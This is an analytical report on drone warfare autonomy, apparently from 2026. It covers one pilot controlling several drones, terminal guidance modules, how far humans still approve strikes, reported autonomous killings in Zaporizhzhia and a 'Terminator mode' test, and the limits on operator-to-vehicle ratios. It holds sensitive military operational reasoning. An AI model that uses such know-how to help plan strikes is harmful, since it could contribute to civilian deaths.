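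If a shortage of pilots had been the only obstacle, and each pilot had gone from flying one drone to five, deliveries could have much more than doubled. The battalion may have given each pilot fewer than five drones, or it may have run short of something else, such as drones or charged batteries.

### Five bombers for one pilot

Lasar's Group, the unit that assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, flew its first remotely piloted aircraft in May 2022, its deputy commander Yuriy-Phoenix says in LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026). The bombers use the Starlink satellite network. A pilot who receives video over the internet can switch drones by opening another connection, even if the drones took off from different places.

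Another unit, Orion, has tested the same kind of link on Vampire heavy drones, which carry supplies as well as bombs. *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet* includes the unit's example of a pilot in a flat in western Ukraine delivering food and ammunition to soldiers in the Kharkiv region.

Lasar's Group began with flights of 3 to 5 kilometres, and Phoenix says it can now send special aircraft 65 kilometres to reach a valuable target. As the distances grew, pilots spent more of their time on the journey. Route-planning software now handles the journey, according to Euromaidan Press.

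In May, three months before that report, Phoenix described different software to LB.ua. The unit's programmers wrote it to help pilots drop bombs more accurately, and it takes half an hour to learn. He did not mention one pilot flying five bombers.

### How much pilot time this saves

Each bomber in this example flies 25 minutes to the target and 25 minutes back. The reported time is slightly longer. The pilot's part is assumed to take four minutes, since the reports say only "a few". If five pilots each fly one bomber, they spend

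5 × (25 + 4 + 25) = 270 pilot-minutes.

If one pilot takes over the five bombers in turn, the total is

5 × 4 = 20 pilot-minutes.

That saves more than 90% of the pilots' time, but it makes the raid slower. Five pilots can launch together, strike between minutes 25 and 29, and have every bomber home by minute 54. One pilot has to space the launches four minutes apart, so the strikes last from minute 25 to minute 45 and the last bomber lands at minute 70. The enemy gets 16 more minutes to move vehicles or prepare its air defences, so a commander who wants to hit all the targets at once still needs several pilots.

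If the bombers fly one mission after another, the pilot can keep working as long as a new one arrives every four minutes. Ignoring the time needed to reload, each bomber completes a cycle in 54 minutes. The most that one pilot can serve is therefore

(25 + 4 + 25) ÷ 4 = 13.5,

or 13 whole bombers.

The ceiling depends heavily on distance. A bomber that covers 35 kilometres in 25 minutes flies at 84 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it takes about 43 minutes to reach a target 60 kilometres away, and the ceiling rises to 22 drones. At 4 kilometres, roughly the range at which Lasar's Group started, the flight takes three minutes and the ceiling is two, so sharing a pilot would have saved little in 2022.

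### Why five and not thirteen

Euromaidan Press does not explain the number five. The most likely reason is that real flights do not keep to an exact timetable. The table shows how much free time the pilot has between strikes if the bombers arrive at even intervals.

| Bombers per pilot | Time between arrivals | Free time between strikes | Share of time spent on strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 minutes | 23 minutes | 15% |
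| 5 | 10.8 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 37% |
| 8 | 6.8 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 59% |
| 13 | 4.2 minutes | 9 seconds | 96% |

A headwind that slows one bomber by a tenth makes it almost three minutes late. With five bombers, the pilot can absorb the delay and still be ready for the next arrival. With 13, the delay pushes back the next strike and the one after it, and the pilot has almost no spare time to catch up.

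Some strikes will also take longer than four minutes. Reconnaissance crews find the targets, but a vehicle may drive off before the bomber arrives, and the pilot may need a second attempt. If each strike took 12 minutes, the ceiling would be five. The number of bombers that ground crews can prepare may also limit the group.

A station sold by the Ukrainian company 3DTech also controls up to five fibre-optic FPV drones, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian deftech company has developed a solution that allows you to simultaneously*. Those drones fly much shorter missions and do not come back, so the same arithmetic cannot explain their limit, which may come from the equipment.

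### When two drones need the pilot at once

Without a timetable, overlaps are common. If each of the five bombers arrives at a random moment in the 54-minute cycle, the chance that at least two arrive within four minutes of each other is

1 − (1 − 20/54)⁴ ≈ 84%.

Staggered take-offs, as in the ministry's system, make overlaps much rarer, though wind and jamming can still cause them.

If two bombers arrive together, one has to wait, and if all five arrive at once, the last one waits 16 minutes. Hovering that long could use almost a third as much energy as the 50-minute return flight. A bomber near the limit of its range does not have that energy to spare, so it would have to turn back with its bombs still on board. Waiting near the target also gives the enemy more time to shoot a drone down, so the software should hold drones further back, in a place where the radio link works. Euromaidan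 Press describes a planning tool from the Ukrainian company Farsight Vision that maps jamming and radio dead zones, which could help planners choose such places.

The published accounts do not give the rule for choosing which drone the pilot takes over first. Starting with the drone that has the weakest battery would save the most drones, but a different drone might be over the most important target.

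A second pilot would help more than one would expect from the simple arithmetic. Two pilots who share ten bombers can handle overlaps better than two pilots with five each, because an idle pilot can take over a bomber that would otherwise wait for the other. Remote piloting makes this fairly easy, since the pilots do not have to be in the same place.

### Pasika and small attack drones

Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, applies group control to FPV drones. David Hambling's Forbes article, reposted by MEXC as *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, describes the company's Pasika system. The operator picks zones on a map and launches the drones together or one after another. The drones fly to their zones without getting in each other's way. The operator then switches between their video feeds, picks targets and attacks. Some of the drones carry another company's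 terminal guidance.

Pasika navigates with small radio units called Sine.Links. A drone works out its position from the signals of nearby units, which are much stronger than those of distant satellites and therefore harder to jam. Systems of this kind commonly calculate distances from the time a signal takes to travel between the drone and points with known positions. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the calculated distance by 30 metres. Andriy Chulyk, one of Sine's founders, says the system is "not centimeter-accurate". It is accurate enough to get a drone to a zone, but a pilot or terminal guidance still has to find a target there, such as a trench.

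Sine's other founder, Andriy Zvirko, claims a three-to-five-fold increase in "operational efficiency" over ordinary FPV flying, without defining the term. The figure is plausible if he means pilot time. Phoenix compares an FPV mission to a ten-minute quad bike ride, and flying only the last two or three minutes would cut the pilot's time by a factor of three to five. The saving is smaller than for the bombers because the flight is shorter and the drone does not return.

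It is hard to tell how widely units use Pasika. Hambling reports that more than 100 manufacturers have integrated "Sine modules or Pasika features" and that hundreds of units use Sine systems. A drone with only a Sine radio would count towards either figure. He writes that Pasika's users were flying small numbers of drones in November 2025, although Chulyk expects one operator to manage dozens eventually.

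Sine's founders insist that Pasika is not an autonomous swarm, although a company profile on Commercial UAV News advertises "swarm flight capabilities". The founders' description fits better because the operator assigns the zones and picks the targets.

On reconnaissance missions, Sine's autonomy modules let a Mavic, a small camera drone, fly to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and return. The pilot only has to turn the camera, so one operator can run several drones, Euromaidan Press reports. But if somebody has to watch the video the whole time, the software saves the pilot work only during the short flights out and back. The operator can still handle several Mavics if other soldiers watch the video. This limit is important because reconnaissance makes up 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy, according to an estimate by Chulyk, who sells these modules.

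Interceptor drones are also poorly suited to this method, because the enemy decides when the targets arrive. An operator can stagger supply flights but can't control the time between incoming Shaheds. Hambling wrote in 2025 that operators were already using Pasika to control interceptors. But RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) still said that companies were developing ways for one pilot to control a group of interceptors. The evidence that this has been done in combat is therefore weak.

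### Tasking or shared piloting?

An operator who marks an area and lets software plan the routes is giving the drones a task, at least for the journey. After they arrive, most of the work is ordinary piloting. The table compares the three uses for each part of the mission.

| Part | Ministry's cargo flights | Lasar's Group bombers | FPV strikes with Pasika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Software | Software | Software |
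| Search | Not needed | Reconnaissance crews | Operator, on video |
| Task allocation | Software plans routes, but who assigns drop points is unclear | Not reported | Operator assigns zones |
| Target selection | Not needed | People | Operator |
| Strike approval | Not needed | People | People |
| Final approach | Pilot | Pilot lines up the drop | Pilot or terminal guidance |

Software reliably takes over only the transit. If the pilot never connected, a drone assigned a search task would still search, but one of Lasar's bombers would reach the target area and have nothing more to do. By this test, group control is mainly shared piloting with an automated transit.

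Some Pasika missions do pass the test. Without a pilot taking over at the end, drones can drop supplies, lay mines or bomb targets that someone has already located. However, these missions do not require the drone to plan anything. An ordinary autopilot can fly to a known point and release a load if it has a list of waypoints and a release command.

Group control also depends on a route with few obstacles. Aerial drones have little to hit between the launch point and the target, but ground robots face craters and unmarked dirt roads. According to Euromaidan Press, ground robots made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid drive themselves only across short stretches where the link fails. The operator has to drive the rest of the way, which leaves little time to look after a second robot.

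For flying drones, keeping a pilot for the last few minutes is cheap. Chulyk estimates that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A night-vision FPV drone that a pilot flies until terminal guidance takes over costs about $700.

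## Which attack decisions stay with a person

In the few minutes that a pilot spends at the controls of a bomber, someone has to notice a target, choose it, permit the attack and steer the weapon.

### Four decisions in one attack

Suppose a drone flies over a road and its camera shows a tank, two army lorries and a bus.

**Detection** means noticing an object that might be a target, and usually labelling it. Software already does this in many products, including Lattice's border towers. The Fourth Law's Anti-Shahed module scans the sky and, according to Euromaidan Press, marks a Shahed at twice the distance at which a person would see it, but the pilot still flies the interceptor.

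**Selection** here means choosing the target, such as a tank. A person normally does this with the products that units use in large numbers. The Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, may be an exception. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that the drone's software helps distinguish a specific target, lock on to it and hit it, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua. "Without a pilot" could mean that the software chooses the target, or that it finishes an attack after the pilot has chosen one.

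**Strike approval** is a person's permission to attack a particular target, such as a tank. Software cannot give this approval, but an armed force can send out a drone that attacks without it.

**Guidance** means steering the weapon to the chosen object. Guided missiles have done this for decades, and Ukrainian drone units delegate it to software more often than any other attack decision.

A person still selects the target, mainly because the software is not reliable enough to do it. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, explains that a manufacturer can combine a chip that recognises targets with another that flies the drone, producing a drone that could attack by itself. The Ukrainian forces she spoke to did not allow this because the software made too many mistakes.

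In a hypothetical example, a drone passes ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. Its software correctly flags nine of the tanks but also flags 1% of the civilian vehicles, which is ten, so more than half of the 19 vehicles it flags are civilian. If a person checks each image, the ten false alarms waste some time, but if the drone attacks whatever the software flags, it attacks ten civilian vehicles.

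### The pilot chooses and the module finishes

A reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched a test of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module with an old Lada as the target. The operator locked onto the car, a green marker on the screen turned red, and the drone dived towards the car by itself. Just before impact, the operator took back control and aborted the attack, leaving the car intact for the next test.

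Simpler systems follow a patch of pixels, which may slide off the vehicle as the drone gets closer. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, says in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* that the company's TFL-1 module uses a neural network to identify the vehicle and track its outline, so the drone can aim for the middle. In 2025 the module added about $70 to the price of an FPV drone.

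At that time the software took over for the last 500 metres. By July 2026 an operator could designate a target, even a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, from up to 1,000 metres away, according to DroneXL (2026). The drone would then complete the strike even if it lost its link.

The longer distance gives jammers less opportunity to interfere, but the person also decides earlier. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs 36 seconds to fly 1,000 metres, and a bus could pull up beside the target in that time. The operator can abort if the link still works, as in the test with the Lada, but nobody can abort when the link is jammed, which is when the module is most useful.

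Guidance of this kind is now routine. DroneXL, citing The Defender, reports that Ukrainian factories fit TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 tested guidance modules from seven companies, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and then hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six companies passed.

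That standard is fairly low, since a module that hits only half the time has a 50% chance of passing. The scenario also had only one target vehicle, so it did not test whether the software could distinguish a tank from a bus.

### How much terminal guidance helps

The best-known figures for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module come from the company itself. In July 2025 it claimed that the module made missions two to five times as successful and added 10 to 20% to the cost (Litnarovych, *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*). That September, Azhnyuk put the improvement at two to four times and the extra cost at 10%. Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, took those figures from a company press release. Euromaidan Press has since quoted Maksym Savanevskyi, the company's communications director, giving the same "two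 to four times" figure.

Resilience Media noted that the company does not disclose what percentage of missions normally succeed. Without that number, the multiple means little. Quadrupling a 10% hit rate for ordinary drones brings it to 40%, but a unit that already hits with 30% of its drones cannot quadruple its rate.

By CSIS's estimates, drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets at least three and a half times as often as drones without it, so The Fourth Law's claim is plausible.

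A trial by a frontline unit is somewhat more independent. All of its first ten launches with TFL-1 hit their targets, according to a Le Monde report summarised by RBC-Ukraine. But ten launches is a small sample, and a drone with a true hit rate of 74% would hit ten times in a row in about one trial out of 20. The trial is good evidence that the module works, but it cannot show how much the module improved the unit's results.

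### What the companies promise

Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told Newdick that under company policy a human always makes "the moral decision behind the use of lethal force". He compared this to launching a cruise missile, and said the AI helps carry out the decision once a person has made it.

The comparison works well if a person sends a drone to hit one particular radar, but less well if the order is to destroy any radar in a valley. Tseng's wording does not rule out the second case, in which software picks the target and nobody checks that it is a radar. The policy is still satisfied, because a person has decided to use lethal force.

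Swarmer's developers likewise say that the operator decides whether to strike. But Kryzhanivska reports that Kupriienko, the chief executive, has also said that operators "set the target and the drones do the rest". These statements are consistent if setting the target means marking a trench on a screen. But it could also mean naming a type of target and an area, as in his example of ten drones hunting tanks, in which case the software selects each tank.

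Anduril's position is clearest for its uncrewed fighter, the Fury. Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) says the designers aim to give human pilots extra seconds before they decide when and how to strike. Anduril says that in the July missile test, an operator told the jet to engage the target. Neither statement is a promise about every product, and Lattice's "Strike" task leaves approval to the armed force that uses it.

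The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves some ambiguity about what is appropriate, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In August 2026, two cases of drones killing without a pilot drew wide attention. They involve different armies and rest on very different evidence.

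On 6 July a Russian Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The following month, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times that AI had guided the drone. The article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

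They told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once it was close, the software was supposed to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank. People had therefore decided to attack a civilian petrol station and had trained the software to recognise certain objects there. The software had a much smaller choice than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests, but it still selected the target, and nobody could approve or stop its final choice.

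The investigators' case rests on several findings, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the roughly six in the group transmitted radio signals. This makes a remote pilot very unlikely, but a drone flying to programmed coordinates would not need one either.
- They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. These can run image recognition, but Russia uses them in several types of weapon, so their presence does not prove that a drone selects targets.
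- The computer's memory was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials say it contained terrain images for navigation, and code that revealed which types of target the drone had learned to attack.

The code is the strongest evidence, because terminal guidance or navigation alone could explain the other evidence, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

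Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. That is a weaker claim than saying the software caused these deaths by its choice of target. The drone hit a wall on its way to the station. It may not yet have selected an object to strike, and no published evidence suggests that it selected the three people.

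### Ten drones in "Terminator mode"

Small Wars Journal's August article covers a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, who described the test to New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. New Scientist published his account in June.

By Kokhanovskyy's account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. People programmed them to fly several kilometres to a designated area and then switch to what he called "Terminator mode", according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026). The drones then searched for targets and attacked them without a link to any person. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones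 to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

If this is accurate, the software did much more than in Zaporizhzhia. People chose a stretch of the front, and the drones chose whom and what to attack there, without a person approving any strike.

Nobody watched the attack, but Ukrainian soldiers later sent piloted drones to look at the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The piloted drones could show the damage, but not what the software had recognised. If the soldiers were in or beside the truck, the attacking drones might have selected only the truck. The accounts do not cover what happened to the other drones, or whether any of them attacked the wrong target.

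Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy would know how such a drone works, but he also makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous attacks, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). His account is therefore a company statement about a single event, and weaker evidence than the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. It is unclear why the Ukrainians did not repeat the test, though an academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred the test had shown that keeping people involved works better.

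### Ukraine's rule and its tests in Crimea

Reports differ on what Ukraine bans. Tom's Hardware says it bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, while Small Wars Journal's August article says it bans using AI in the final stage of interception. The second version is almost certainly wrong, because the defence ministry is openly buying AI guidance for that stage. The ministry says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike".

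In July 2026, shortly after he lost his job as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov described a Ukrainian drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Meduza says there are no reports of deaths from those strikes.

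Fedorov's statement is much better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's account that Ukraine has let software select targets in real attacks, because Fedorov ran the ministry for six months. The two could both be true if the ministry counts the order to launch as the decision to strike, or treats tests as exceptions.

### How much one approval covers

The cases differ mainly in how much a person had decided before the software took over. The table includes two cases from earlier sections for comparison.

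| Case | What people settled | What software decided | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with TFL-1 | The particular vehicle | The path over the last 500 to 1,000 metres | Company, defence ministry and a brigade commander |
| Swarmer's drones at a trench | The search zone and the order to engage, and possibly the target itself | Which bomber attacks and when, and possibly the target | A serving officer |
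| YFQ-44A missile test | The digital target and the decision to fire | The manoeuvre, and perhaps the moment of release | US Air Force and Anduril |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | The petrol station and the types of object to attack | Which object to hit, if it got that far | Ukrainian investigators, with Nvidia confirming the computer model |
| "Terminator mode" test | The area | Whom and what to attack | One drone maker |
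| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Not reported | The target | The former defence minister |

The attacks delegated most fully to software are the hardest to verify, because a drone without a link sends back no video and leaves no record of an operator's commands. Investigators could work out what the Molniyas were meant to do only because some failed to explode and the computer they examined was not encrypted, and Russia could easily encrypt later ones.

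## What limits how many vehicles one operator can run

Companies that sell tasking software often advertise a ratio of one operator to many vehicles. This ratio can mislead, because the operator may have a dozen colleagues who prepare the drones, plan the flights and watch the video.

### Who counts as crew

Swarmer's software cuts the crew for a mission from nine people to three, Defense One reported after interviewing Kupriienko. The three are a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. Cherevko gives the same figures for missions that usually involve three drones.

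Swarmer uses three people for three drones, or one person per drone. It can still fairly say that one operator runs all three, because the planner and navigator do not control any. The old crew of nine was probably three people per drone, although neither article explains the number. If so, the software cuts the crew by two-thirds, but there would be more than one drone per person only if the same three people handled a larger group.

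None of the three jobs involves carrying or arming drones. The table shows the number of drones per person, depending on who is counted, assuming the crew stays at three and each drone needs two ground handlers.

| Who is counted | 3 drones | 8 drones | 20 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Operator, planner and navigator | 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Those three and the handlers | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

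Going from three drones to 20 multiplies the number of drones per operator almost sevenfold, but raises the number per crew member by only 40%. The crew ratio, in the bottom row, can never reach 0.5 because each extra drone adds two people to the crew. On a reconnaissance mission, it would be even lower if somebody had to watch each drone's video.

The ratio of vehicles to operators also doesn't measure how much each vehicle achieves. Sine Engineering argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones in difficult missions, according to Euromaidan Press. Sine sells the automation, so ten is probably a best case. Still, an operator with one very good drone may be more useful than an operator with five poor ones.

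### Ground handling

After a funding round in September 2025, Kupriienko said one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but the number was lower in practice. He blamed physical preparation more than software. "Each drone requires a team that will carry it, prepare it, check it," he said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn*. His account is credible because he sells software and is describing a limit that better software would not remove.

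One team could prepare 20 drones in turn, but at ten minutes each, the last would be ready more than three hours after the first. A commander who wants them all over the target at the same time needs more teams or has to leave finished drones waiting where the enemy might find them.

Explosives add to the work. In the Pentagon's test on 8 January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida, a single operator commanded three types of armed FPV drone, an official told DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). Three drones hit three inflatable tanks, and the operator had plenty of help from special operations troops, Marines and Air Force bomb-disposal specialists. This falls far short of Auterion's conclusion, reported in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*, that one person can now deliver "combat power previously reserved for entire formations".

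Automating the launch can increase the number of people needed, as Lesin of the Nemesis brigade warned about launching interceptors from ground robots. He gave no breakdown, but somebody presumably has to load, drive and repair the robot as well as look after the drones. A unit might still accept a larger crew to keep people away from the launch site, which Russian forces may attack.

Vehicles can also need people after something goes wrong. Navy crews, for example, spent a night towing idle drone boats to shore.

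### Radio capacity

Network capacity limits how many drones can operate together, and in Swarmer's early missions the drones overloaded their networks. If the drones send less information, the network can support more of them, but each has less information about the others.

Video needs more bandwidth than coordination messages. If a drone reports its position ten times a second in 100-byte messages, it sends 8,000 bits a second. A modest video stream might take two million bits a second, as much as the position reports of 250 drones. An operator may therefore be able to track the positions of hundreds of drones over a link that can carry video from only a handful.

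Group control partly avoids the need for good video from every drone, because the pilot watches only one at a time. Drones that search on their own could send still pictures of possible targets, but a person approving a strike from a still picture cannot see whether a bus is about to drive past.

### Jamming

A jammer that covers a valley can cut off every drone in it, so an operator running ten drones there may lose contact with all of them at once. When the link returns, the operator has to find out what each drone did in the meantime.

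Links between drones are harder to jam than the link to the operator because they are shorter. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a transmitter 500 metres away is 400 times as strong as one from an identical transmitter 10 kilometres away. A jammer has to overcome that extra strength. But strike approval still has to come over the long link from the operator.

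The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning generally still needed some communication with an operator. Terminal guidance has since reduced that need, but only after a person has chosen the target.

Fibre-optic cable defeats jamming but does little to increase the number of drones one operator can run. Each drone trails its own cable, so drones launched from the same place have to keep their cables from crossing. This seems manageable for small groups, since the 3DTech station controls up to five such drones, but it would be much harder with hundreds.

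### Several decisions at once

The pilot-time calculation for bombers works because the pilot can space out their arrivals, which is not possible in an attack where everything hits at once.

Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to look at each target and approve a strike. With three targets, the first approval is 20 seconds old by the time the operator gives the last one. With 20 targets, it is 190 seconds old, and a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has moved about 2.6 kilometres. The operator can check a target again, but the other approvals get older in the meantime.

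According to Auterion, the operator at Camp Blanding designated the targets. The strikes were nearly simultaneous, so the operator must have done this before they began. Designating targets in advance was safe there because they were inflatable tanks, which can't move on their own.

Faults also compete for attention. If each drone has a 5% chance of needing a person's help during a flight, an operator with one drone will usually have nothing to do. With 20 drones, the chance that at least one needs help is

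1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

and on about one flight in four, two or more will.

In an interview summarised by Kryzhanivska, Kupriienko said that a person can intervene if something goes wrong with one drone, but that this becomes impossible with a swarm. Engineers therefore have to prepare the software for lost communications, navigation errors and payload malfunctions. On this view, running more vehicles per operator depends on foreseeing these problems before take-off.

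That is hard to reconcile with his account of strikes. He told Euromaidan Press that the software can cancel a task or change the target, but that a person makes the final decision to strike. If the software changes several targets at once, the operator has to examine several new ones when there is least time. The operator can delay the attack or approve the changes without examining them properly.

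Swarmer's training times point to the same difficulty. Kupriienko says someone who has just left school can master the system in half an hour, while an experienced pilot takes a few hours because pilots ask so many "what if?" questions. An operator with 20 drones will need answers to those questions.

### Ground robots

Ground robots such as DevDroid's still need an operator for most of each trip. The company's Oleh Fedoryshyn points out that Tesla took ten years to make its car autopilot work, even on marked roads that weren't being shelled.

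A single ground robot can need more than one operator. Sam Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, told Defense One that Russian and Ukrainian units often use a drone overhead to guide a robot to its target. One job then takes two vehicles and may take two operators. Bendett added that the fibre-optic cables some robots use can be damaged or cut.

A ground robot is also harder to leave unattended than an aircraft. An aircraft that loses its link can often fly home above obstacles, but a robot stuck in a crater stays there until someone steers it out or fetches it.

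### Mixed fleets

A unit rarely has 20 identical vehicles. Suppose an operator orders a group made up of a quadcopter, a small fixed-wing aircraft and a ground robot to watch a crossroads for an hour. The quadcopter can hover over the crossroads, but its battery lasts 30 minutes. The aircraft can stay for two hours but has to keep circling, and the robot can stay all day but cannot see over a hedge.

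Software can divide work sensibly among vehicles only if it has comparable data on each one. One maker may report the battery as a percentage and another as a voltage, and the software can't work out the remaining flight time from either number alone. A list of the tasks each vehicle accepts, like the one Lattice keeps, prevents the worst mistakes. But two drones that accept the same search order may search at very different speeds, and a planner that treats them as equal will leave part of the area unsearched.

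The number of connections also grows quickly. If engineers connect 12 makes of vehicle to five control programs separately, they have to build and maintain 60 connections. With a common standard, each make of vehicle and each program needs only one, for a total of 17. This is the main attraction of government-owned standards such as the one for the Air Force's uncrewed fighters, but a standard helps only with products whose makers follow it.

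The Camp Blanding test used three types of drone on a common communication system, but all three were FPV drones, which are far easier to combine than a mix of aircraft, boats and robots.

### The Orchestrator contest

The Pentagon's $100 million Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge is meant to produce a single product that handles mixed fleets. The DIU launched it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group on 13 January 2026, and companies had until 25 January to enter. Twelve days is hardly enough time to start developing a product, so the organisers were evidently looking for software that already existed.

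The contest is a series of sprints, each covering a harder part of the problem. Companies that fail a sprint drop out, and those that succeed can move directly to follow-on contracts. Officials promised that companies would work beside operators and prove their software in an operational environment.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wanted people to give orders in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Clicking through menus is roughly how operators assign tasks in Lattice's published manual. Speaking is faster, especially with many vehicles, but ordinary language is often vague. An order to "keep the boats away from the harbour" could mean the enemy's boats or the operator's own. The software has to pick a meaning or ask, and each question takes up some of the operator's attention, which the product is supposed to save.

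Donovan also said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. This may be the hardest requirement to meet as the fleet grows. A person can follow the reasons for three drones' movements but probably not for 300, so the software would have to summarise them and the operator would have to trust the summary.

In the Department of War's progress announcement of 19 November, carried by Newsroom America, Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL involved in the programme, said the department and industry were building capabilities that cut operators' workload. The announcement does not include a measurement of that workload, the number of vehicles or the names of companies still in the contest. The department plans to publish the results when the challenge ends. Ten months after the launch, outsiders therefore cannot tell how many vehicles the best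 entry lets one person run.

### Swarm Forge

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs a separate series of trials called Swarm Forge, which focuses on small drones. Its call for proposals, CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), states that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to deploy large numbers of cheap, coordinated robots. Software companies can't fix the lack of doctrine, so a unit may have a product that works but no agreed way to train with it, supply it or use it in battle.

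The call set these conditions for the trial, known as a Crucible:

- Each participant had to fly at least four drones at once.
- The control and autonomy software had to work across several suppliers. Different models from one company did not count.
- The drones had to operate with poor, interrupted or missing communications.
- They had to work in a "non-deterministic manner", which means responding to events instead of following a fixed script.

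The main missions were reconnaissance and "Find, Fix, Finish", military shorthand for finding a target, tracking it and attacking it. CDAO wanted the drones to complete these missions autonomously from start to finish, but it also specified "meaningful human command".

CDAO chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for Crucible 2, including Anduril, Auterion and Shield AI (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The event was scheduled for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding. Some of the 25 would only observe, so the list does not show how many swarms flew. Swarm Forge is supposed to produce packages of drones, software and tactics that are ready for units in 90 days or less, but CDAO does not appear to have published any results from the June event by early December.

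The two programmes show that the Pentagon is not yet convinced the software works. Officials would have had little reason to ask for a minimum of four drones if they had already seen one person run 50 drones from several makers under jamming. The programmes do not show that the software fails, because armed forces often hold contests to choose between products that already work.

Nathan Ecelbarger, whose U.S. National Drone Association helped run the January test, says the Marine Corps has demonstrated one drone per operator. He told DefenseScoop that higher ratios, perhaps with hundreds of drones, are an open question that "won't be solved on paper or powerpoint".

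### Claimed, demonstrated and reported in combat

The largest numbers of drones per operator are forecasts. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, predicted that swarms of hundreds of drones under a single operator could reach the front in 2026, according to dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator*. As of December 2026, the largest groups that Swarmer reports in combat have eight to ten drones.

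Large groups of drones have flown together since at least 2016, when the United States tested more than 100 micro-drones, according to SAN. Many accounts of drone flights leave out how many people ran them, so the number of drones per operator can't be calculated.

The combat figures in the table are higher than some of the figures from demonstrations, partly because test ranges have stricter safety rules and partly because Ukrainian units have one pilot run several drones only on missions that suit that arrangement.

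| Evidence | Case | Vehicles per operator | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | Kostenko's forecast for 2026 | Hundreds | Forecast, not a description of an existing system |
| Claimed | Sine's Pasika | Dozens, eventually | Users were flying small numbers in November 2025 |
| Claimed | Swarmer | 20 or more | Kupriienko says the number is lower in practice |
| Demonstrated | Swarmer's largest reported test | Unknown | 25 drones, but no published number of operators |
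| Demonstrated | Camp Blanding, January 2026 | 3 armed drones and a leader drone | Stationary targets and help from other troops |
| Demonstrated | Applied Intuition UK in Wales, April 2026 | 1 | Eight drones, each with its own pilot for safety |
| Demonstrated | F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | 1 | The operator was also flying a fighter |
| Reported in combat | Swarmer, typical mission in 2025 | 3 | A planner and a navigator also took part |
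| Reported in combat | Swarmer, larger groups | Up to 8 or 10 | No published crew size for these missions |
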